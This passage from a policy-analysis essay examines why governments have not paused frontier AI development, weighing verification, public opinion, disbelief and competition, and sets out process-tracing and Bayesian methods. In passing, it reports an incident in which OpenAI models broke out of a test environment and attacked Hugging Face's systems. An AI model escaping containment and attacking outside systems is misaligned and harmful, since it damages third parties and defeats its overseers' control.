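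Doubt that a pause could be verified would have been reasonable in 2023. Shavit's design was new and had many unsolved problems, and according to Baker and colleagues, only a handful of papers examined the verification of frontier AI over the next two years. But an official who had studied a pause closely enough to conclude that verification was the main obstacle would probably have left some trace, such as a request for technical advice. The doubt therefore better explains why a government would consider a pause and reject it than why it would neglect the idea.

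Governments also accepted promises from companies without being able to verify them, as in Seoul in 2024. The comparison is limited because governments gave up nothing in return for those commitments, whereas a state that joined a pause would be holding back its own industry.

Research spending is a better test of whether officials' doubts were sincere. An official who wanted a pause but thought it couldn't be verified should want to fund better verification tools, and the cost would be small. IFP reports that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. If each costs $500,000 a year including equipment, the whole field costs about $25 million a year, less than a tenth of the £240 million that Britain gave its AI Security Institute in 2025.

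Governments have paid for some work on verification. The British institute joined Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in a pilot of confidential model testing, a building block for verification. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's description of the site doesn't name the government or the sum. Intelligence agencies may have spent more in secret, but the field has only about 50 people, some of whom work for companies and non-profits, which is too few for it to have been a priority in any large government's unclassified work.

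IFP wants the American government to do much more. It proposes a consortium of government and industry to build test clusters, which might cost tens of millions of dollars each, and a complete data center whose work outsiders could verify. It also recommends research programs at the National Science Foundation and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The precedent is Project Vela, a research program on detecting nuclear tests that DARPA's predecessor began in 1959, four years before the United States signed the test ban.

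A government could refuse to fund such research and still sincerely doubt that a pause could be verified, if it thought the technical problem hopeless or also opposed a pause for other reasons. Funding the research wouldn't prove that a government wanted a pause either, because verification has another use. Baker and colleagues note that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers use American chips, it could replace some export bans with narrower rules and let its companies sell more. Given this second use, low spending looks more like inattention than a deliberate choice.

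### The employees' request

In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies asked the US government for such tools. The letter had 1,134 signatures, including Dario Amodei's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). IFP later counted more than 1,300. All the signatories named on the first day worked for companies building frontier models, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

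The letter asked the government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) noted that the letter did not call for an immediate pause. The employees wanted governments to have the option of slowing down before they needed it. A minister could therefore support the request while opposing a pause, and could not dismiss it by saying the tools did not exist.

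The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Competing companies had the same problem as competing states, but a government could solve it for companies by law.

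The US government's response that autumn dealt with AI more broadly. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An accord with American companies could help verify what they do, but not what Chinese companies do.

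A new task force has a better opportunity to answer the employees. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported on 5 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and that it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027. If governments made an agreement before the new tools were ready, the agencies Clayton oversees would have to do much of the checking, so the task force can ask them what they could detect now. If it dismisses a pause as unverifiable without asking them, or without recommending any research, the charge of pretext will be much easier to support.

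## Disbelief in the danger and weak public pressure

Governments ignore most proposals that nobody in power wants and few voters demand, even without a specific reason to refuse them, such as rivalry with China, the desire for growth, lobbying or doubts about verification. A government would probably have studied a pause if its officials had thought AI dangerous enough to justify one, or if voters had been ready to punish it for doing nothing. If neither was true, the idea could have failed without any competition from China, and there would have been no government interest in a pause for the scaling policies to displace.

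Researchers who leave out disbelief and weak public pressure will attribute their effects to other causes. For example, Ahmed (2026) reports in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* that President Trump called talk of AI risks a hoax and also warned that controlling the pace of American laboratories would give China a significant advantage. In September he said that the feared events "won't happen". A researcher who recorded only the warning about China would count him as evidence for the rivalry explanation, although his disbelief alone could account for his refusal.

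### How much doubt it takes

Officials can think a catastrophe unlikely and still have reason to pause. By the rough estimate given earlier, a six-month American pause would cost at most $57 billion in its first year. Suppose officials value each life at $10 million, a little less than American agencies do. Human extinction would kill about 340 million Americans, a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. If a pause removed 1% of the risk, it would be worth its cost as long as the chance of extinction was above about 0.17%. If a financial crash made the pause ten times as expensive, that threshold would rise to about 1.7%.

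An official who accepts these figures and still rejects a pause must think either that extinction is very unlikely or that pausing would barely reduce the risk. Someone who holds the second belief may still fear AI but expect six months to be too short for safety researchers to achieve anything.

Ministers rarely calculate like this and tend to wait for visible harm when experts disagree, so inaction is weak evidence of what an official believes. Officials' statements about the danger are better evidence, and British officials have made many.

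### Unlikely, or just far away?

An official who doesn't believe in the danger sees no point in a pause at any time. An official who thinks the danger is distant may reject a pause now, but should want the legal powers and means of verification to be ready later. Belief that the danger is distant therefore better explains why a government would not adopt a pause than why it would not study one.

British ministers were playing down extreme scenarios before any scaling policy existed. In June 2023 Paul Scully, the technology minister, told a conference that badly managed AI could create "dystopia" but that people should not focus only on a "Terminator-style scenario", according to LBC's *AI has potential to create ‘dystopia or utopia’, minister says* (2023). That October the Government Office for Science, in *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, found too little evidence to rule out an existential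 threat from future systems, but added that many experts thought it very unlikely.

In February 2024, a House of Lords committee judged in *Large language models and generative AI* that existential risks were almost certain not to appear within three years and highly likely not to appear within ten. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means a probability of 80% to 90%, which would leave a 10% to 20% chance of such risks appearing by 2034. The committee may not have meant its words so precisely, but a government that took them literally had good reason to begin preparing.

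The Labour government elected in 2024 wanted to change the tone of ministers' statements about AI. UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering* (2025) reports that Feryal Clark, then the minister responsible for AI, accused the Conservatives of turning public opinion against the technology by dwelling on "doomsday scenarios". Her complaint was more about how the Conservatives talked about the danger than about how likely it was, since a minister can believe a danger is real and prefer not to discuss it. It also shows that public pressure and official belief are not independent, because if ministers stop discussing a danger, fewer voters will ask them to prevent it.

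### Narayan's nine weeks

Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* describes Kanishka Narayan, a later AI minister, as familiar with the arguments for AI safety, though "certainly not a 'doomer' himself". The head of his office had been a fellow at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risks.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic scientist who had defended scaling policies in 2023, agreed and put the risk above 10%. When Ahmed asked about Coxon's claim at the Labour conference, Narayan said that governments had to take such warnings seriously and that testing was "clearly insufficient". But he was much more focused on cyberattacks, though also concerned about biochemical risks and models exceeding their instructions.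 He thought that turning this into an existential question required "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic.

A few days later he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). He may have used the word because he thought the danger was unreal, distant or overdramatized. His answer at the conference suggests the first, because he questioned the reasoning behind the prediction, not its date.

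In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that the government took the laboratories' warnings "extremely seriously", then turned to social harms such as fake intimate images and children's use of social media. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that he also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". A rule about release would not have prevented the summer's incidents, which all arose in testing or development. An official who mainly feared losing control of a model would want limits that begin before release.

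By the end of November, the government's own experts had made the danger harder to dismiss. In a letter of 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. Burnham read part of the letter to MPs the next day. The institute concluded that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it remained highly uncertain about this (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

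Two days after Burnham's appearance, Lynch (2026) reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* that Narayan had suggested he was worried AI could cause human extinction. Nine weeks earlier, Narayan had called the case for that risk a severe stretch.

If disbelief was the main obstacle to a pause, the British government should begin to examine one after this change of view. Burnham's four guardrails, as the Prime Minister's Office lists them, do not include a pause, though the first, that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, might require a power to halt training. Only a few days have passed, and Burnham's new Cabinet committee on AI could still commission an analysis of a pause. If it has not done so by the time Britain is negotiating its proposed "Manchester Compact" in 2027, disbelief will be a poor explanation for the omission.

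Ministers may instead have believed in the danger but thought that companies had it under control, as the scaling-policy explanation predicts. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask how the government had assessed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and whether it still thought the companies' voluntary commitments sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A detailed answer would help distinguish officials who doubted the danger from those who trusted the companies to manage it.

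### What Americans tell pollsters

American polls contradict the simplest version of the public-pressure explanation, that voters did not want a pause. In April 2023, weeks after the Future of Life Institute's letter, the research organization Rethink Priorities found that twice as many Americans supported a pause as opposed one. YouGov, using different wordings, had found about 60% support. Later polls by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, and by the Future of Life Institute itself found majorities for slowing AI or for withholding superhuman AI until it is safe.

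The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC), which has no such cause to promote, asked Americans in September 2026 about the speed of AI development.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute with YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Slow down or speed up AI development | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
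| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Only the first question is about a pause. A person who thinks AI is developing too fast may want a halt, a tax on data centers or better protection for truck drivers. In the same month, a Quinnipiac University poll found 73% of Americans somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). That figure combines mild worry with serious fear and doesn't show what the respondents wanted done.

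Concern about the speed of AI development is common in both parties, but more so among Democrats. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought development was too fast. The poll's overall margin of error is 2.9 points. If Republicans made up two-fifths of the sample, their margin would be about 4.6 points, so they may be almost evenly split.

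In the same poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half gave competition with China that much importance. If American politicians refused a pause because of China, they were not following most voters' priorities. But respondents could call every goal very important, whereas an election forces them to choose between goals.

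### From opinion to votes

A candidate can lose votes by taking the more popular position on AI if its opponents are more likely to change their vote over the issue. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 64,000 think AI is developing too fast and 8,000 think it is developing too slowly. If one in 200 of the first group would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who promised a slowdown would gain 320 votes. But if one in ten of the second group would, perhaps because they work in the industry, the candidate would lose 800.

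Voters also lacked an obvious party to reward. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, a voter who disliked his position might still have supported him because of taxes or immigration.

On 3 November 2026, voters made a separate choice about data centers, siding against them in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states that would restrict construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

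These votes did not pause frontier AI development. A company blocked in one county can build in another, and companies can keep training models in existing data centers. The results also don't measure national opinion, because campaigners are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where opposition is already strong. Still, the votes show that people will restrict the AI industry when they can do so directly and the burdens fall on them.

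The data-center measures differed from a pause in two ways. The harm was local and familiar, and people could vote on the measure without giving up their preferred candidate. Either difference could explain why voters acted, so the votes don't show that people care about their water but not about extinction. A California ballot initiative to halt the training of more powerful models would help show which difference mattered, because it would offer a direct vote on a much more abstract danger.

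### Support without action

Majority support for a pause shows that American voters did not oppose one, but they may still have cared too little to make politicians act. Inferring this from the lack of action would be circular. The claim needs separate evidence, such as polls that make people rank AI against other issues, or constituents' letters to their representatives.

The evidence is mixed. In the New York primary that the AI super PACs fought over, both leading candidates campaigned on AI safety, presumably because they thought it would win votes, at least among Democrats in that district. Elsewhere, data centers were prominent in the midterm campaigns, which may have let politicians respond to worries about AI without considering a halt.

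The British government's recent shift owes more to what officials believe than to public pressure. According to Byrne, Burnham told MPs that the AI Security Institute, the laboratories and other leaders had prompted his intervention. He did not cite voters. His account may be incomplete, because politicians like to say that they follow expert advice, but it fits the timing, since the institute's letter arrived on 29 November and he called for international guardrails the next day. Expert warnings therefore seem able to change a government's position without an election, so officials' earlier doubts about the danger are a more plausible cause of the neglect of a pause in Britain than weak public pressure.

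## How process tracing could tell these causes apart

Every proposed cause would lead to the same outcome, in which no national government pauses AI development, so the outcome alone cannot show which causes were at work. Comparing countries statistically would not help much either, because few countries host frontier developers and other governments may have followed the United States, which leaves too few independent cases.

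Researchers use process tracing to test causal claims about a single case. They work out what traces each proposed cause should have left as it led to the outcome, such as a memo, a deleted paragraph or a meeting on a particular date, and then look for them. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) teaches the method partly through a Sherlock Holmes story, because detectives reason about suspects and clues in much the same way.

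### Four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests in 1997, and Andrew Bennett and Collier later refined his scheme. The tests differ in how much an explanation gains by passing and loses by failing. Imagine a ministry that thought about studying a pause and dropped the idea in December 2023. Four finds would test the scaling-policy explanation:

- A straw in the wind is weak evidence either way. The minister gives a speech in 2024 that praises scaling policies. This is slightly more likely if the policies displaced the pause, but ministers praise many things.
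- A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to survive. The ministry's mail log shows that officials received a scaling policy before they dropped the pause. If they had never heard of one, it cannot have satisfied them. Passing proves little, because officials receive many documents and ignore most of them.
- A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, but its absence does little harm. On a draft list of options, an official has crossed out "moratorium" and written "company thresholds cover this" in the margin. Few officials leave such notes, even when that is what they think.
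- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. The ministry's rules make officials record every reason for dropping an option, and the complete file gives scaling policies as the only reason. If the file did not mention them, the explanation would fail. Real files are seldom so complete, though several weaker tests can together achieve the same result.

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, because the same document can serve as a different test under different assumptions. For example, if officials could have heard about scaling policies by phone, a mail log with no emails about them is only straw-in-the-wind evidence.

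### Bayes' rule

Process tracers increasingly express this reasoning in the odds form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly the researcher favors one explanation over another before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are how strongly they should favor it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, advise researchers to estimate this ratio by imagining in turn that each explanation is true and asking how surprising the evidence would be.

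Suppose a researcher finds a government paper from June 2023 with one line rejecting a pause because rival countries would continue. If competition with China explains why the government passed over a pause, the probability of such a paper is perhaps 0.6. If scaling policies explain it, officials should have been more open to a pause in June, three months before the first policy came out, so the probability might be 0.2. It is above zero because someone may have used the argument once without it affecting the decision.

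The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3. A researcher who began with even odds should now favor competition by 3 to 1. One who began by favoring scaling policies by 4 to 1 should still favor them, but only by 4 to 3. Fairfield and Charman suggest that a researcher can report the likelihood ratio and let readers apply it to their own starting odds, since these differ from person to person.

Fairfield and Charman also recommend measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The June paper provides about 5 decibels. They would call evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, and reaching that would take seven independent papers of this strength.

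The same arithmetic shows how the four tests differ. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the odds, which start at even, compare the scaling-policy explanation with the competition explanation.

| Test | Probability if scaling policies were the cause | Probability if competition was the cause | Odds if the researcher finds it | Odds if a thorough search does not find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
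| Straw in the wind: the speech | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 to 1 for | 1.2 to 1 against |
| Hoop: the mail log | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 to 1 for | 8 to 1 against |
| Smoking gun: the note in the margin | 0.1 | 0.002 | 50 to 1 for | 1.1 to 1 against |
| Doubly decisive: the complete file | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 to 1 for | 20 to 1 against |

Fairfield and Charman would drop the named tests, because how strongly evidence supports an explanation is always a matter of degree. They point out that in one of Bennett's own illustrations of a smoking gun, the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.05, a ratio of only 4 to 1. The names are still useful for planning a search. A researcher with a week in an archive should probably begin with the hoop tests, because a failure could eliminate an explanation with little work.

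The probabilities are arbitrary to a substantial degree, as Fairfield and Charman concede. But a researcher who writes "the paper suggests that competition was more important" makes the same judgment without showing it. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports a similar remark by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys. Numbers also show where two people disagree. Someone who thinks that officials mention foreign rivals out of habit might put the second probability at 0.4 instead of 0.2, which would reduce the ratio for the June paper from 3 to 1.5. The disagreement would then be about officials' habits, and other papers from the same ministry could settle it.

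### Why silence about a pause explains so little

Most official papers on AI do not mention a pause. Suppose the probability that a 2024 AI strategy leaves it out is 0.95 under the competition explanation and 0.93 under the scaling-policy explanation. The likelihood ratio is then 1.02, so the omission barely favors the competition explanation. Twenty such strategies would move even odds only to about 1.5 to 1, even if governments wrote them independently, and governments often copy from one another.

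The ratio is close to 1 because people proposed these explanations to account for the silence, so all of them predict it. Silence can help establish that a government neglected a pause, but it is weak evidence about why.

Silence is informative when one explanation predicts that officials would speak up. In the Holmes story that Collier uses, a guard dog does nothing on the night that someone takes a racehorse from its stable. The dog would have barked at a stranger, so Holmes suspects someone it knew. Similarly, when a minister has to reply to a legislator who proposes a pause, a minister who thinks that scaling policies make a pause redundant would have good reason to say so. Suppose the probability that the minister doesn't mention the policies is 0.3 under the scaling-policy explanation and 0.8 under competition. The omission then favors competition by about 2.7 to 1. A researcher should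 therefore spend less time on strategies that omit a pause and more on replies to people who asked for one.

### When several causes are true at once

The same minister may fear China, want growth and find the companies' promises reassuring, although the examples so far treat competition and scaling policies as alternatives. In *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, Zaks (2017) considers explanations that truly exclude each other "exceedingly rare" in social science, and distinguishes mutual exclusion from three other relationships between explanations.

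Coincident causes contribute separately. Lobbying might keep a bill off a legislature's calendar while disbelief in the danger keeps a ministry from considering a pause. Congruent causes work together. Competition might make ministers unwilling to halt AI development, while scaling policies give them something else to offer worried voters. In an inclusive relationship, one explanation contains the other. The scaling-policy explanation is part of the lobbying explanation if companies wrote the policies to prevent stricter rules. In all three cases, strong evidence for one cause does little to rule out the other.

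Fairfield and Charman nevertheless want researchers to compare only hypotheses that exclude one another. The two positions can be reconciled. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, explain that hypotheses can share a cause and still be mutually exclusive, if each gives a different account of how the causes produced the outcome. They object to claims like "this matters, too", which are too vague to predict any particular evidence. For example, "greed and grievance both cause rebellion" could mean either of two hypotheses that need different evidence: that each adds separately to the risk, or that greedy leaders succeed only where followers have grievances.

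For AI, the clearest way to separate the stories is to ask what officials would have done if one of the causes had been absent. For competition and scaling policies there are five possibilities:

1. Scaling policies alone. Officials would have examined a pause if the policies had not existed. An end to competition with China would have made no difference.
2. Competition alone. Officials would have examined a pause if they had not feared China. The absence of scaling policies would have made no difference.
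3. Both needed. Officials would have examined a pause if either cause had been absent.
4. Either enough. Each cause was sufficient, so officials would have examined a pause only if both had been absent.
5. Neither. Officials would have ignored a pause anyway, because of disbelief in the danger or some other cause.

Suppose a researcher sets aside the fifth possibility for now and gives the other four equal chances. The June 2023 paper is likely if either cause was enough on its own, but unlikely if both were needed, because no scaling policy existed yet and officials should have been willing to examine a pause. The researcher then finds a 2024 memo in which the same office drops the idea of a halt on the grounds that company thresholds cover the danger.

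| Possibility | Probability of the 2023 paper | Probability of the 2024 memo | Chance after the paper | Chance after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling policies alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 12.5% | 26% |
| Competition alone | 0.6 | 0.02 | 37.5% | 8% |
| Both needed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 12.5% | 26% |
| Either enough | 0.6 | 0.1 | 37.5% | 39% |

Critics of scaling policies claim that governments would have examined a pause if the policies had not existed. That is true under the first and third possibilities, whose combined probability starts at 50%, falls to 25% after the paper and rises to 53% after the memo. Critics would hold up the memo as a smoking gun, and it nearly eliminates competition as the only cause. But their claim is still only about as likely as not, because officials who had already rejected a pause over China may have found a second reason to reject it.

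Seven causes can combine in 127 ways, not counting the different ways they could interact. Bennett and colleagues recommend starting with simple hypotheses and adding complicated ones only if the evidence requires them.

### The traces to look for

Each cause should leave traces that the others would not. The table lists the most useful trace of each cause and the finding that would most weaken the case for that cause.

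| Cause | Trace it should leave | Finding that would count most against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling policies | Officials list a halt as an option before September 2023, and the same office later replaces it with company thresholds | The office dropped the halt before it had heard of any scaling policy |
| Competition with China | Officials drop a national pause because China would continue, and study whether China would join one | Officials refuse to examine a joint pause even on the assumption that China would comply |
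| Economic growth | A finance ministry estimates the cost of a pause, or objects to one on grounds of investment | Officials expected a pause to cost little and still did not study it |
| Lobbying | A company's wording or figures appear in an official draft soon after a meeting | Officials had settled their position before any company or its allies approached them |
| The Paris summit | Work on risk thresholds includes what to do when a model crosses one, and stops when France sets the agenda | The work had already stopped, or never included a halt |
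| Doubt about verification | Officials ask technical advisers whether anyone could detect cheating, and the advisers say no | Advisers said that a pause was verifiable, and officials still dropped it |
| Disbelief in the danger | An internal risk assessment rates catastrophe as negligible | The officials who passed over a pause privately rated the danger as serious |
| Weak public pressure | Political advisers report that voters do not care enough about AI to change their votes | Advisers warned that inaction would cost votes, and ministers still did nothing |

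Some findings would count against one explanation but not against similar ones. For instance, if officials refused to examine a joint pause that they expected China to honor, their reason could not be fear of falling behind, but it could be a desire for economic growth.

TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, from a British center for evidence on higher education, repeats Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel's advice to be equally tough on every hypothesis. A researcher can introduce bias by testing a favored explanation first and bringing in the others only to deal with anomalies. This is a particular risk with the scaling-policy explanation because it started the dispute, and both its supporters and its opponents tend to read every document as being about it. One precaution is to write down a probability for each cause before opening the files.

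### Explaining something that did not happen

A researcher who studies only recorded decisions will miss a proposal that officials never took up, since it may leave no drafts, votes or other records. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) criticized other political scientists for looking for power only where people make decisions. They argued that powerful people can also confine decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures, a practice they called nondecision-making.

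An idea can disappear without anyone ordering its removal. Bachrach and Baratz discuss what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept will see them all pass, and may look powerful even though Congress has set the limits. Similarly, a civil servant who expects the minister to reject a pause may leave it off the list of options. The minister then never refuses a pause, and the final papers don't mention it. An earlier, longer draft might include it, or the civil servant might describe the omission in an interview.

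Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of a nondecision mixes covert control of an agenda by particular people with a political system's general bias toward some issues over others. The difference matters for AI because most versions of the lobbying explanation require someone to have acted to keep a pause off the agenda. Growth priorities could work as a general bias, with officials assuming that any halt was out of the question. If a pause is missing even from the papers of offices that no company had contacted, bias is the better explanation.

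Researchers can also study an event that did not happen by comparing cases, as Crenson did with the steel cities of Gary and East Chicago. East Chicago adopted pollution controls earlier than Gary, so general indifference to pollution at the time is a poor explanation for Gary's inaction. Crenson also compared dozens of other cities and found that pollution tended to stay off the agenda where industry had a reputation for power.

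No government has adopted an AI pause, so no country can serve as a comparison case the way East Chicago did. A researcher can instead compare how one government treated different technologies. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, Britain announced its support for an international moratorium on licenses for deep-sea mining until scientists knew more about the effects on marine life. British ministers therefore had no objection in principle to halting an activity while the science was uncertain. But no company was yet mining the deep seabed commercially, so that halt cost Britain almost nothing. The growth explanation predicts that Britain would support this moratorium but not an AI pause, though ministers may also have found damage to the seabed easier to believe in than a catastrophe caused by AI.

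Nina Tannenwald's research on nuclear weapons comes closer to process tracing in the strict sense, and *Teaching Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) uses it as an exercise. Tannenwald asked why the United States, having used nuclear weapons in 1945, did not use them in Korea, Vietnam or the first Gulf War. She argued that a moral taboo had developed against using them, and tested this against rival explanations. Some of her evidence comes from officials who complained about the taboo and had no reason to invent a constraint they disliked. The equivalent for AI would be a message from an official who wanted to study a pause, telling a colleague why nobody would let them.

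### Public reasons and private papers

The political scientist Nathaniel Beck rejected Tannenwald's whole approach. Collier reports that Beck found the reasons policymakers give interesting, but thought studying them was different from studying why they acted. In Beck's view, policymakers tell stories, and researchers are happy when they like the story.

As Beck says, a stated reason is not a cause, but it can be evidence of one. Fairfield and Charman would have researchers treat the fact that a particular person made a statement as evidence, without assuming that the statement is true. They imagine an adviser who claims that Congress approved a pension reform because the president had appealed to the public. If the president's staff had bribed members of Congress, the adviser might well tell the same story, so the claim is weaker evidence than it seems.

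A minister's statement about AI works the same way. Suppose a minister tells a critic in Parliament that a pause is unnecessary because companies have promised to stop when they must. The probability of this answer might be 0.5 under the scaling-policy explanation and 0.3 under the growth explanation, since a minister who cares mainly about investment would rather talk about safety promises than admit that motive. The ratio is only 1.7 in favor of the scaling-policy explanation. If the minister writes the same thing in a private note to the finance minister, who would be happy to hear about investment, the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.05, for a ratio of 8.

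Drafts and option papers are usually better evidence than speeches for this reason. They also contain alternatives that the final version leaves out, and their dates can show whether an argument came before or after a decision. But they too are written for an audience. Civil servants write to persuade their ministers, and some know that a journalist may one day request the file.

Researchers can also overcount repeated statements. Press offices give ministers agreed lines, so five ministers may give the same answer within a month. A researcher who treated the five answers as independent would multiply five ratios of roughly 1.7 and get about 13 to 1. But once the first minister has used the line, the other four answers add almost no evidence. Fairfield and Charman require the researcher to ask how likely each new piece of evidence is given everything already counted. This solves the problem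 in principle, but they admit that it can be extremely hard in practice.

### When the papers will become available

The best evidence, the government's own records, will also take the longest to appear. Under Britain's 20-year rule, departments must normally transfer records selected for preservation to the National Archives by the time they are 20 years old. Papers from the months around the Bletchley summit should therefore arrive by the end of 2043, apart from any the government withholds for reasons such as national security.

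The US Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers the papers of presidents, vice presidents and their closest advisers. The public can request them from five years after a president leaves office, but a president can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years. For Joe Biden's administration, those periods end in January 2030 and January 2037.

Freedom-of-information requests can be much faster. A British department must normally reply within 20 working days, but it can withhold policy-making papers if it judges that the public interest favors secrecy. American agencies such as the Commerce Department can withhold drafts and advice for 25 years. Still, such requests produced the minutes of OpenAI's meetings with the European Commission within about a year.

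Even an unsuccessful freedom of information request can help, because a British department must usually say whether it holds the information. A researcher could ask for any analysis of a pause in AI development written between March and September 2023. If the department replies that it holds none, that is direct evidence that it never studied the idea, provided that it searched properly and kept its records. If it refuses because the papers concern policymaking, some analysis probably exists, and the department may have considered a pause and rejected it rather than overlooked it.

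Public inquiries can make governments release records sooner. The British inquiry into the Covid pandemic obtained private messages that ministers had sent in 2020 and published many of them in 2023. An inquiry into a serious AI incident could obtain and publish similar records about AI policy.

Until government files are opened, researchers must allow for some causes leaving more public evidence than others. Ministers readily say in public that they want growth or intend to beat China, but they seldom say that a company talked them out of something. Suppose that successful lobbying leaves a revealing note in 30% of cases, that such a note never exists otherwise, and that the public can see a tenth of the files. A researcher who finds no note should then lower the odds on lobbying by only 3%, compared with 30% if every file were open. A lack of public evidence is therefore a stronger reason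 to doubt that competition or growth was the cause than to doubt that lobbying was.

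## A first test: official documents of 2023 and early 2024

Britain's government and the US Senate both had opportunities to discuss a pause before Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. By the end of October, British officials had included the approach used in such policies in a government paper. Comparing what officials wrote and said before and after September helps to distinguish why governments first passed over a pause from why they continued to do so.

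| Date in 2023 | Event | What it contains about a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Future of Life Institute's open letter | A call for a six-month pause, with a government moratorium as the fallback |
| 29 March | UK white paper on AI regulation | No halt in the framework it proposes |
| 16 May | US Senate hearing | Two senators reject a moratorium |
| July | Companies' voluntary commitments at the White House | No halt among the six commitments that Britain later listed |
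| September | Anthropic's scaling policy | A promise to pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| 27 October | UK paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* | Advice that companies prepare to pause |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit and declaration | No halt |

### The white paper of March 2023

The British white paper is weak evidence of how officials reacted to the open letter, because they had finished the paper before many people had heard of the letter. The letter had just over 1,100 signatures on the evening of 28 March, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). Ministers presented the white paper to Parliament the next day.

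The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is better evidence of what ministers thought before anyone pressed them for a pause. It proposed five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply without new legislation at first. The foreword, the summary and the description of the principles do not mention a pause, moratorium or halt. But several of the ministers' choices counted against one. They wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and a limit on training is a rule about the technology. They thought that legislating too early would put undue burdens on businesses, and they wrote that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk rather than intervening in all cases".

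Growth came first among the framework's three objectives, ahead of public trust and Britain's standing as a leader in AI. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, also put it first when she presented the paper to the Commons, saying in her *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* that AI was bringing "stronger growth, better jobs, and bold new discoveries". The white paper does refer to a "global race", but ministers described the goal as a lasting market advantage for British companies, not military superiority over China.

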